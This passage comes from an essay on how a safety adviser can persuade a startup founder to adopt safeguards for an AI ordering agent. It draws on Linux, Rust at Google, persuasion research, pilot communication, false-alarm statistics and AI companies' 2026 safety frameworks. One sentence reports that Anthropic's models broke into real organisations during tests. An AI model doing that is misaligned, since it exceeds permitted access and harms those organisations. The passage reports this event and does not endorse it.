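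| Outside test | 10 | $700,000 | $280,000 | $28,000 |
| Staged release | 60 | $420,000 | $210,000 | $3,500 |

On these figures, Amber's advice is good management. The caps and the test together take 13 days and remove 58 per cent of the expected loss, so a company could sensibly move its engineers to other work after that. The order of the table slightly understates the value of the staged release, because it halves only the loss that remains after the other two. If it went first, it would save $500,000, or about $8,300 per engineer-day, but it would still rank last.

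Suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance each year that the agent will do $5 billion of harm to people outside the company. Perhaps thousands of copies make the same mistake in the same week and hospitals run out of supplies. The expected harm is $25 million a year. The caps don't help, because every order is within its limit, and the outside test doesn't help, because the fault appears only when many copies are running. The staged release halves this risk, since the company would probably notice something wrong while it had few customers. The release now saves $12.5 million plus the original $210,000, or about $212,000 per engineer-day. It now ranks first, with more than twice the figure for the caps.

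This ranking depends heavily on the 0.5 per cent yearly chance of the larger disaster, which nobody can measure. The staged release would tie with the caps if that chance were about 0.23 per cent, and with the outside test if it were about 0.06 per cent. A builder who thinks it is 0.01 per cent will put the staged release last, using the same arithmetic as the adviser.

The adviser and the builder could also agree on every number and still rank the requests differently. The company would bear the $50 million loss, but people outside it would bear most of the $5 billion, which the company couldn't pay anyway. If the company counts only its own losses, the staged release still saves only $3,500 per engineer-day. If the builder keeps ranking the adviser's request last, the adviser should find out whether the builder doubts the probability or isn't counting other people's losses.

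Doing the quick measures first is only a small mistake in this example. If the agent is already in use and the risk is spread evenly over the year, spending three days on the caps first delays the staged release and adds about $104,000 in expected harm. Never starting the staged release adds $12.7 million a year. Starting with the quick measures is therefore a good plan if they reduce the catastrophic harm themselves or make the builder more likely to take the measure that does.

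### Reporting before blocking

In Linux, an easy first step did lead to a stricter one. The Linux kernel is the core program that manages a computer's memory and hardware. In November 2017 Kees Cook, a developer who works on kernel security, submitted changes that restricted which parts of the kernel's memory could be copied to and from ordinary programs. Late in development he had learned that two legitimate parts of the kernel broke the new rules. He no longer thought the changes had been tested enough, so he added a fallback mode.

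Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the last word on what goes into the kernel, was furious that the work had started out any other way. In an email thread headed *usercopy whitelisting for v4.15-rc1*, Torvalds (2017) wrote that the kernel had managed without these rules for more than a quarter of a century, and that security people couldn't suddenly impose them and crash whatever disobeyed. He wanted them to begin by warning about anything that looked dangerous. Perhaps a year later, once they were confident that the warnings had caught all the normal cases, they could do something more drastic. (He also called some of them morons. Builders don't always worry about tone as much as advisers do.)

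Cook (2017) replied the same day that he had already changed the series to issue warnings in several places. But later in the thread, Wunner (2017) quotes him as saying that people who cared strongly about such defences often asked him to switch them on by default.

A few days later Torvalds explained his reasons at length and more calmly. He said that security specialists think the job is done once they stop a bad memory access, but developers still have to find and fix the bug. Killing the program makes this harder, because the bug is probably in some rarely used driver, and if the whole machine dies, the developer may never get a report. In his experience, the bad access almost always came from an old bug that had caused no trouble until the new protection made it fatal, not from an attack. Users are unhappy too, and if an upgrade stops their machine from working, they will be nervous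 about the next one.

The blog Errata Security (2017) agreed with him. It argued that memory bounds checks, which security people regard as a defence against buffer overflows, are mostly a debugging tool, and that switching them on for the first time exposes many bugs that had never mattered.

Torvalds also didn't count three months on a company's own servers as experience, because servers use few of the drivers and programs that the public uses. He considered a few months on ordinary phones, running Facebook and Candy Crush, much better evidence. Similarly, testing the founder's agent on fake orders in her office for a month would miss many of the problems it will have in six hundred real kitchens.

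Linux accepted the restrictions in early 2018, with a fallback that only warned about violations. Its developers removed the fallback in late 2021 because they seemed to have dealt with the violations, and the kernel has blocked such copies since. So the reports led to blocking, but it took nearly four years instead of one.

An attacker could have exploited a forbidden copy during those years, because the warning didn't block it. This was tolerable because Linux users were no less safe than before. Warnings alone would be a poor way to handle a new danger that can ruin a company the first time it appears. The founder could get the benefit of reporting without that risk by having customers keep approving every order for the first month after launch, while the system recorded each time an agent tried to use a card that wasn't its own customer's.

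### New code in a safer language

Among the requests Amber thought Topaz would hate was rewriting the software in another programming language. Google found an approach that took less work for Android, its phone operating system. Much of Android is in C and C++, where a programmer can easily write past the end of a piece of memory, as in Amber's buffer overflow. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such mistakes. Google left the old code in place and wrote more and more of its new code in Rust. This works because old code has already had years of fixes, so most memory bugs are in new or recently changed code.

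Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In *Rust in Android*, Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reported that these flaws made up less than 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. He gives 70 per cent as the industry norm.

In about five million lines of Rust, his team had found one potential memory vulnerability, a buffer overflow that they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical figures for C and C++. One bug is very little to base a rate on, but even if five more had gone unnoticed, the rate for Rust would still be over 800 times lower. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people have had much longer to look for vulnerabilities in the C and C++ code.

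The effect on development speed surprised Google. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Among medium and large changes, engineers had to roll back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep concluded that the safer way of working was now also faster.

Amber asked Coral, hopefully, whether projects with good security practices might work so much more cleanly that they reached the market first. Coral said that anyone who found a fast way to build something carefully could always turn it into a faster way to build it carelessly, and that no programming language would ever make it hard to write bad programs.

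Google's figures don't refute Coral, because an engineer could presumably write Rust even faster if nobody reviewed it. Rust also prevents only some kinds of mistake. The British bank whose cash machines failed to connect a PIN to an account could have made the same error in Rust. But Coral compares a careful project with the fastest careless one imaginable, while a builder compares a safety measure with what she does now. Compared with her current practice, a measure can make her system safer and save her time, and an adviser who assumes that safety is always a burden may overlook such a measure.

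The comparison is imperfect because Google reported on its own project and didn't assign the languages at random. Teams may have used Rust for jobs that were easier to start afresh, although many of the same engineers wrote both languages. Review time also leaves out the effort of learning Rust. Vander Stoep guesses that review sped up so much between 2023 and 2024 because the team had grown more expert. Google therefore probably put in that effort before it saw the gains, and a founder with a launch in November may never reach them.

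Google's approach would also suit her less well, because it concentrates on whatever is new. If she gave a separate card store only to each new restaurant, the six hundred that have already signed up would still share one and be no safer.

### Half a day with the developers

An adviser who doesn't know which measure to ask for could ask for a workshop. *Light-touch Interventions to Improve Software Development Security* (Weir, Blair and colleagues) describes one at a company of about fifty people that sold accounting and planning software. About fifteen developers played a game about choosing defences, then spent an hour and a quarter working out who might attack their product and why. With the follow-up meetings, this took about 60 hours of the team's time and 15 of the facilitator's.

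As a result, the developers added a tool that checks the software components they use for known vulnerabilities. They also realised that their customers competed with each other and might want to see each other's data, so they began checking who had permission to see what. (The founder's card problem is similar.) They rated the process a little under three out of five. But the company's lead architect said afterwards that security fixes had taken most of the time set aside for architecture, leaving less for things like performance. A small request had led to quite a large one, though the team's leaders were already interested in security and had plans of their own.

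Weir and colleagues contrast this with two failed attempts by others. In one, consultants challenged a team and taught it about the security problems in its product, but the team was under pressure to add features and put those first. In the other, an outside specialist demonstrated flaws to 37 members of a large project but offered few solutions. The adviser should therefore bring the two-day fix to the meeting along with the problem.

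In *Interventions for long-term software security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues held workshops at three organisations and interviewed people again after twelve months. They found that the benefits had lasted, and that the workshops could work for teams with little or no security experience.

The largest trial, reported in *Incorporating Software Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2022), involved 88 developers at eight organisations, with about five hours of workshops for each group. It aimed to get product managers, who decide what a team works on, to take security seriously. The developers were asked "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" and then looked for ways that preventing it would benefit the business. Product managers became notably more involved in four of the organisations and somewhat more in two others. The teams that knew least about security gained most. Workshops led by a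 team's own manager did much better than those led by developers, although there were only eight groups to compare.

Weir and colleagues acknowledge that nobody measured whether the resulting products were safer. The developers' selling points for security are also a concern. Of the fifty they came up with, only two were about avoiding a disaster, and most were about pleasing customers. One company began offering its clients gold, silver and bronze levels of protection. This is sensible when the client bears the risk, since a client who chooses bronze is risking its own business. It doesn't work for the $5 billion disaster, because that would harm people who aren't clients and don't get to choose.

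### Does a small yes lead to a bigger one?

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked householders in California to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those they had first asked to display a small sign about safe driving. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and it is the best-known reason to think that making a small request first makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

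The experiment is less clear than its reputation suggests. A post on Macmillan Learning's website for teachers points out that Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they had asked to do the small thing, whether or not they agreed, and didn't report how many did. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis, found that the effect was small even under the best conditions, with a correlation of 0.17. If half of all people said yes overall, about 58 per cent would say yes with the small request first and 42 per cent without it. The technique also needed a cause that benefits other people, which a safety request usually has. The time between the two requests made no difference, so an adviser could come back weeks later.

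Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, identified several processes that may affect how someone who has agreed to one request responds to the next. She may start to see herself as a person who does such things, or may want to be consistent, but she may also feel pushed and resist. The founder could easily resist if the adviser presents each request as the last one.

The opposite technique, door-in-the-face, is to make a request so large that the other person will refuse it, and then make a smaller one. In the same meta-analysis, its effect was 0.15, and only when the second request followed quickly. When psychologists repeated Robert Cialdini's 1975 experiment on another continent about 45 years later, a similar share of people complied. The adviser could demand that the founder cancel her launch and then settle for two days' work. He shouldn't do this unless he thinks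 she should cancel it, because otherwise she would be right to suspect his motives.

Other experiments suggest that offering people a cheap measure can reduce their support for an expensive one. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked Americans about two ways to cut carbon emissions: a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and a nudge that enrolled households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. When participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax, 70 per cent chose to. When they could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, support for the tax fell to 55 per cent.

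The nudge reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem. In another of the six experiments, which emphasised how much the tax would cost people, offering the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 per cent, while offering a nudge about pensions made no difference. People with policy expertise were affected too. Among 641 graduates of a public-policy school, 76 per cent supported the carbon tax if they considered it first, but only 59 per cent if they considered the nudge first. Considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge.

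These were imaginary decisions about public policy, and nobody has shown that engineers treat safety measures the same way. But the possible loss is large. In the $5 billion example, the caps save $300,000 a year and the staged release saves $12.7 million. If getting the caps lowered the chance of getting the staged release by more than about 2.4 percentage points, it would be better not to ask for them. In several experiments, support for the tax fell by 15 points or more.

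The two lines of research may differ because nobody could think a small sign in a window had solved dangerous driving, whereas participants in the carbon experiments generally thought the green electricity plan would do at least as much as the tax. If so, a small step is risky when it looks like a solution. It is safer when it plainly isn't one, or when it reveals more of the problem, as a test or a log can.

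In their last experiment, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that telling participants how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax from 60 to 72 per cent among people who had considered both, and hardly changed support for the nudge. The adviser can do the same in two sentences: "Separating the cards takes two days, and I'd do it this week. It does nothing about credit agreements, so I'd still start with fifty customers." The founder may refuse to start with fifty customers, but she won't think that separating the cards has dealt with the credit agreements.

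### Promises that cost little today

If a builder won't take an expensive safety measure now because she doesn't believe the danger exists, the adviser can ask her for an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event appears. Holden Karnofsky made a detailed case for such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and by then several AI companies had adopted versions of them.

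A sceptic gives up little by making the promise because she doesn't expect to have to carry it out. Suppose the measure is the 60-day staged release, and she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that she will have to do it. She would then expect the promise to take 1.2 engineer-days on average, plus the work of watching for the trigger. An adviser who thinks the chance is 50 per cent would expect the same promise to produce 30 days of safety work. Both can be pleased with it without settling whose estimate is right.

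However, the builder has to keep the promise at a bad time. When the trigger appears, the system has just become more powerful and valuable, and a competitor may be close behind. The builder usually also decides whether the trigger has appeared and whether the promise still makes sense.

OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this in 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. Under the 2025 version, a model that reached "High" needed strong safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in hacking ability for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical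 model for hacking, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The commitment had some effect, since OpenAI admitted that the model had crossed the line and acted in August before it was certain. It is less clear how much the commitment restrained the company. OpenAI judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough, and anyone who assumed a Critical model would stay in the laboratory was wrong. OpenAI might also have tightened its controls that August without any framework, because the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier.

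Anthropic dropped the hardest part of its safety policy before it had to act on it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 said that it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic did follow part of the policy in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But a new version, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

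A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only leave a careless one in front. But Anthropic already knew about competitors in 2023, and a promise that lapses when rivals are close is least useful in a race, when people most want it. Even so, Anthropic did pause some work that summer. In August it said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into real organisations during tests. This suggests that an embarrassing incident can be at least as effective as a written pledge at getting a company to act.

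The adviser can learn from both companies when he drafts a trigger and a response for the founder. The trigger should be a logged event, so nobody has to debate whether it happened. The response should be quick and already built. For example, if any agent tries to use another restaurant's card or accept credit, the system switches customer approval back on for all six hundred within an hour. If the agents were emptying every allowance at a steady rate over a day, that hour would cost £125,000, which the company could refund.

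The system should do this without waiting for the founder's permission. She could still change the code, but only deliberately, and she could agree to tell her investors or customers first. If she is as sure of the agent as she says, she gives up very little by making this promise. If she objects that it might go off all the time, the adviser learns something important about how sure she is.

### When the cheap step becomes the whole plan

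Suppose the founder spends the two days separating the cards, then launches to all six hundred customers. By January the adviser wants to know whether separating the cards was a first step or the only one.

He should worry if she answers a question about credit agreements by talking about the cards. That would be crowding out, with one finished measure standing in for everything he was concerned about. He should also worry if the next step has no date or has been postponed repeatedly. Torvalds's "maybe in a year" became four years, but the kernel developers kept dealing with the violations in the meantime. If the founder's log shows that agents tried to reach a blocked card forty times in December and nobody has asked why, the log isn't leading to further action.

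The agent may also have changed while the safeguards stayed the same. If it now has a newer model and a £20,000 limit, a safeguard that was adequate in November may no longer be enough.

People keep some easy measures because they impress others. Coral imagines a startup leader who tells investors that his system rejects over nine thousand common passwords and shows 36 of those passwords on a slide. This impresses the investors, especially one who sees his own password there. The measure has some use, but the investors have no way of knowing what it leaves out.

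The adviser can also fool himself by mistaking a more receptive founder for a lower risk. When he thinks the founder has become much more receptive, he should try to name a harm that has become less likely since they started talking. The simplest check is to list the worst things the agent could do and, beside each, the measure that makes it less likely. The larger company in the earlier example could finish both its caps and its outside test and still have no measure to list beside the $5 billion.

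## How plainly and urgently to state the danger

The adviser hasn't told the founder about some of the worst things he thinks an agent like hers could do. He fears what will happen when people trust such agents with far more than groceries, and on bad days he thinks it could end with everyone dead. On Thursday he talks to her about payment cards instead. That may be a sensible place to start, or he may be hiding the most important thing he believes.

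### Starting with today's failures

Aryeh Englander talks about AI safety mostly to engineers who work on practical applications, and he was puzzled that others found it so hard to interest people in the subject. He begins with the problems of current AI systems, which can score well on their objectives in unwanted ways, cause damaging side effects and are hard to test. He also points out that companies have reasons to cut corners. He adds only at the end that the same problems could be catastrophic in a much more powerful system.

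He recalled hardly any pushback. Listeners often reached the conclusion before he did. Sometimes he offered a reason not to worry, such as the claim that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a powerful system without safeguards, and they refuted it themselves. He remembered real resistance only when he had begun with the long-term dangers, or when the listener already knew the arguments and had dismissed them as science fiction.

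Englander called this anecdotal. A reader who had also found people agreeable, but had seen almost none of them change what they did, asked whether Englander had seen anyone change. He said he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting safety projects. Another reader pointed out that an engineer could accept every present failure and still think these are the usual troubles of a young technology, which people will fix before the systems matter. To explain why that might not happen, the adviser has to talk about systems that pursue goals nobody intended. So engineers won't always see how severe the danger is from present failures, and the adviser may at some point have to tell them.

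A third reader recalled the blogger Dynomight, who got hostile reactions to a post about the particles that ultrasonic humidifiers put into the air. He rewrote it to concede at the start that humidifiers don't always produce particles and that the ones they do produce might be harmless. The hostility disappeared, although most of the content was the same. This suggests that gentle openings can help, but Dynomight was conceding doubts he actually had.

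### Saying "extinction" out loud

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he says that people who understand the danger are often too cowardly about it, especially in politics. By cowardice he means leaving out what they think the real problem is, and he doesn't object to politeness.

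He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including a superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares thinks listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief, and treat the belief as embarrassing too. They also notice when a request doesn't fit the reason given for it. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, but which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares asks why supporters who really thought everyone might die would want an annual report. A friend who had helped draft the bill concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concedes that they each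 took the veto as support for what they already believed.

He puts more weight on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time, which surprised even the friend. But most of the AI workers and elected officials they approached declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. Endorsing the book also didn't require anyone to postpone a product.

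Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that such anecdotes show which beliefs people will accept, but are little evidence of how to express them. He thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. He also warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it, since she may wonder whether you think she's an idiot. Soares agreed that nobody should condescend, and wanted people to find the part they were confident about and speak from that confidence.

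Soares particularly objected when people who think the chance of disaster is large argue that AI deserves attention even if the chance is tiny. The argument misrepresents what they believe and sounds like a familiar trick, one that the academics Hobbhahn spoke to suspected him of using. Soares went too far when he added that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. Commenters knew informed sceptics who put it at about 1 per cent, and the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project ended at 0.12 per cent. His advice to state the probability you actually believe still applies, even if that is 1 per cent.

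### Choosing an order and hiding a belief

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made the harsher argument in their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They had met many people who thought that progress towards AGI should stop, but who publicly supported milder policies because a stop seemed infeasible. They also argued that everyone who kept quiet made the people who did call for a stop look like a fringe, which let companies present their own safety policies as the reasonable middle ground.

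A reader objected that this isn't what most people mean by a lie. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, unless she is dishonest about her preference elsewhere. This seems right, but the exception supports much of Leahy and Alfour's argument, because it means an adviser may ask for his second choice but shouldn't let people think it's his first.

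He can choose which subject to raise first without hiding anything. He can check this by imagining the founder reading his private notes afterwards. She has no cause for complaint if he wrote "cards first, then credit agreements, then the bigger worries if she's interested". But if he wrote that the cards are a pretext and he wants the company to close, he has deceived her, even if everything he told her about the cards was true.

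He can leave out a belief that isn't his reason for the request. He wants the cards separated because an agent could spend the wrong restaurant's money, and he would want that even if he had never heard of human extinction. But if he asks for a launch with fifty customers because he thinks nobody should be giving money to such agents yet, he should say, "I'd rather nobody released this kind of agent for now. If you're going to, I'd start with fifty." She may reasonably trust his number less after hearing this.

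An adviser at a company building the most capable AI systems can seldom avoid mentioning extinction. If he wants the company to delay a model because he thinks it might help kill everyone, a smaller danger won't justify such a large request. A builder who hears only that the model might help terrorists will reasonably offer to filter questions about weapons instead of delaying it.

### What co-pilots say to captains

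An adviser can also name the right danger so softly that the builder misses it. In January 1982, as an Air Florida jet began its take-off from Washington in the snow, the co-pilot saw that the engine instruments looked wrong and said that it didn't seem right. The captain reassured him. The co-pilot repeated his doubt, then added that maybe it was right. The plane hit a bridge over the Potomac, and 78 people died.

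Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied how pilots word such corrections. They gave 157 pilots at three American airlines descriptions of eight incidents in which the other pilot had made a mistake, and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. In one, the pilot at the controls is flying towards a storm 25 miles ahead and will reach it in less than four minutes. The researchers sorted the requests into six kinds.

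| Kind of request | In the cockpit | To the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "That's a lot of cards in one place." |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to split them up." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "How would you like to split them up?" |
| Suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's split them up." |
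| Shared obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "I think we need to split them up before the launch." |
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Split them up." |

Captains mostly gave commands, while co-pilots mostly hinted. In the riskier incidents, captains raised their share of commands from 47 to 63 per cent. Co-pilots used statements of shared obligation four times as often as in the less risky ones, but these made up only 16 per cent of their requests, and hints were still the most common. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reports that when co-pilots proposed to do something themselves, such as calling air traffic control, they asked permission 57 per cent of the time. Captains simply announced what they would do in 91 per cent of such cases.

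Hinting doesn't seem inevitable. Among 376 pilots from three European countries, the difference between the ranks was smaller, and some co-pilots switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

Fischer and Orasanu then had 63 other pilots rate the wordings. Captains and co-pilots both thought that a statement of shared obligation would work better than a command, even in a dangerous situation. They rated a request as more effective, and no less direct, when it came with a reason. Captains even rated a co-pilot's hints as more effective than his commands. But "effective" here meant both suitable for the problem and good for relations in the crew, so being tactful raised a hint's rating. The raters had also just read about the storm, whereas a busy captain might not know what the hint was about.

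This evidence suggests the adviser could reasonably say, "I think we need to split up the cards before the launch, because an agent can read all six hundred." If she dislikes hearing "we" from someone who doesn't work there, he can rephrase to avoid the word and keep the rest.

On real flights, co-pilots sometimes don't even hint at a danger. After one crash in icing conditions, American investigators attributed the first officer's silence to a "steep authority gradient". She had 2,109 flight hours and the captain had 13,935. His colleagues called him a guru. The Flight Safety Foundation says the investigators also cited a 1992 report on 249 British airline pilots, in which nearly 40 per cent of first officers admitted they had failed to pass on safety concerns.

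### Four steps, and whether people climb them

Trainers in aviation and medicine teach people to raise a concern in steps, which they call graded assertiveness. The versions differ in detail, but a common one runs from a hint to an intervention. For the founder it might go like this:

1. A hint: "Six hundred cards in one store makes me nervous."
2. A stated concern: "I'm worried that an agent will pay with another restaurant's card, and I think you should fix it before the launch."
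3. A challenge: "If you launch like this, you could lose more in a day than you have in the bank. What would stop that?"
4. An intervention: the co-pilot takes the controls. An outside adviser has no controls to take, so he has to find someone who does.

A speaker can start gently and still be sure of becoming more direct if he decides beforehand when to do so. He can also skip steps when time is short, as when a co-pilot is four minutes from a storm and can't wait to see whether a hint works.

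Hospitals teach shorter formulas. The nurses' course described in *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* includes the two-challenge rule and CUS. Under the two-challenge rule, a person who gets no proper answer to a concern raises it again and then takes it further. CUS stands for "I'm concerned, I'm uncomfortable, this is a safety issue".

It is less clear whether such training changes what people do. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of a 50-minute workshop on 71 practising anaesthetists in Boston. Thirty-five attended it before a simulated operation with three occasions to speak up, and 36 attended it afterwards. The workshop made no significant difference on any occasion. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a large one would probably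 have shown.

O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, found mixed results across fourteen attempts to get hospital staff to speak up. A workshop similar to the one in Boston helped, although its participants knew they would get chances to practise. In another attempt, nurses reported improvement after watching videos in which senior staff said they expected nurses to speak up, then drawing up plans for doing so. A later hospital study, *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, concluded that communication training isn't enough by itself, and gave staff a simpler way to pass concerns upwards.

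The Boston anaesthetists often said that they had kept quiet because they weren't sure there was a problem. They found it easier to speak up when they were certain about the consequences of doing so, or when they had a second opinion. The adviser should therefore check the facts with the developer before he worries about phrasing. He can also agree with the founder in advance that "this is a safety issue" is a request to stop and look, since the phrase is more useful if the founder knows what it means.

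### How often a good warning is wrong

An adviser who speaks up more often will also be wrong more often. Suppose that 5 per cent of releases have a serious flaw. Two advisers each catch 80 per cent of the flawed ones, but the careful adviser also flags 10 per cent of the sound ones, while the jumpy adviser flags 40 per cent. The chance that a flagged release really is flawed is:

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × share of sound releases flagged)

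| Out of 1,000 releases | Careful adviser | Jumpy adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed releases flagged (of 50) | 40 | 40 |
| Sound releases flagged (of 950) | 95 | 380 |
| Chance of a flaw after a warning | 30% | 9.5% |
| Chance of a flaw after no warning | 1.2% | 1.7% |

So a careful and fairly skilful adviser's warnings are wrong seven times out of ten, but a builder may still do well to act on them. If a pause to look for the flaw costs $200,000, and the flaw would cost $50 million, the pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 200,000 / 50,000,000, or 0.4 per cent. Even the jumpy adviser's warnings are right far more often than that.

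Unfortunately, his silence also justifies a pause. A release that neither adviser flags still has a chance of a flaw well above the 0.4 per cent threshold for pausing, so on these figures the company should pause before every release and ignore them both. This happens because the calculation assumes that a pause always finds the flaw. If a pause finds only one flaw in five, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. The company should then pause only when at least one adviser warns of a flaw, which gives the builder a reason to listen.

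The comparison is also a little unfair to the jumpy adviser, who should catch more flaws because he warns more often. Suppose he catches 95 per cent. If the builder pauses every time, and each pause finds a fifth of the flaws, his warnings save $475 million over a thousand releases and cost $85.5 million, a net gain of $389.5 million. The careful adviser's warnings save $400 million and cost $27 million, a slightly smaller net gain of $373 million.

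The jumpy adviser does better than the careful one only while the builder keeps listening. If she ignores about one in twenty-four of his warnings at random, he loses that advantage. If she ignores half, he saves her roughly half as much as the careful adviser does. An adviser who considers only the loss from each pause will therefore warn too often.

He can protect himself by telling her in advance how often he expects to be wrong: "About seven in ten of my warnings will turn out to be wrong, and I think they're worth checking anyway." This prepares her for false alarms, though it sounds weak. If his estimate is right and the warnings are independent, there is about a 35 per cent chance that his first three will all be wrong, so she shouldn't dismiss him if they are. There is only about a 4 per cent chance that his first nine will all be wrong, so if that happens she should suspect that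 he is wrong more often than he claimed.

They need to agree on when a warning counts as wrong. People usually call it a false alarm if the harm never happens, but it would be fairer to record whether the flaw was there when they looked. Otherwise, if the founder separates the cards and no agent ever uses the wrong one, good advice will look like a false alarm.

No adviser can build a track record of correct warnings about human extinction. Humanity has outlived every warning so far, and if one came true, nobody would be left to give him credit. He has to earn trust through smaller predictions, such as what the agent will do when a card fails.

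### False alarms about tornadoes

Weather forecasters have much more experience of this problem, since about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the recent share of false alarms in each area. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people than would otherwise be expected. This suggests that false alarms make people less likely to take cover.

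Survey evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to act. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, though they had little idea how many false alarms their county had. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported on surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. These respondents also misjudged how common false alarms were locally, but the actual frequency didn't predict whether they took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, readier to act.

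Simmons and Sutter's result deserves some weight because they counted deaths, whereas the surveys relied on what people said they did. However, areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure. So false alarms probably do some harm, though less than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

A founder may be less patient with repeated warnings than a householder, who loses only half an hour in the basement and doesn't personally resent the weather service. The founder would pay for each pause and know who suggested it. That impatience matters because, in the calculation above, a small loss of attention was enough to cancel the advantage of warning more often.

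### Sounding sure

If the person raising the risk gets something wrong, the founder will also judge him by how sure he sounded. In a 2007 experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one, until both made a mistake. The mistake did more damage to a witness who had been confident about that detail, and one who had admitted doubt about it could then seem more credible. In a 2013 study by Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun, confident advisers were more persuasive when people couldn't check their accuracy, but confident errors hurt their credibility when people could.

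He needn't hedge everything, though. In 2018 Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported that people preferred advisers who seemed confident, but didn't generally dislike uncertain advice, such as a probability. An adviser can say confidently that the chance is about 30 per cent.

He is also surer of some claims than others. He can say flatly that the agent can read every card, because the developer has confirmed it. He doesn't know how often the agent would use the wrong one, and should say that they could find out with a test. "There may possibly be some risk around credentials" hides this difference. If the founder then finds one thing he got wrong, she can't tell which claims he would still stand behind.

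### Fear, and something to do about it

Speaking plainly about a disaster is frightening, and psychologists have studied frightening messages for seventy years, mostly about health. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people. Messages meant to frighten moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was larger when people were also told they could do something about the danger. The researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired.

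A 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok found only six experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it. In those, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. A 2000 meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear without a remedy produced the most defensive reactions.

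The meta-analyses disagree about whether fear without a remedy is useless or only less effective, but all three favour including a remedy. The adviser has one for the cards, two days' work that would prevent much of the loss, so he can tell the founder that she might lose £3 million when she has £1.2 million in the bank. If he tells her that AI may kill everyone, she can do very little about it by November, and may protect herself by deciding that he is a crank. At an AI laboratory, someone could follow the same warning with a request to delay a particular model or let outsiders test it.

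A fear appeal usually comes from a health authority that its audience, such as smokers, already believes. A founder or engineer who doubts the danger will want to see the evidence before the remedy.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

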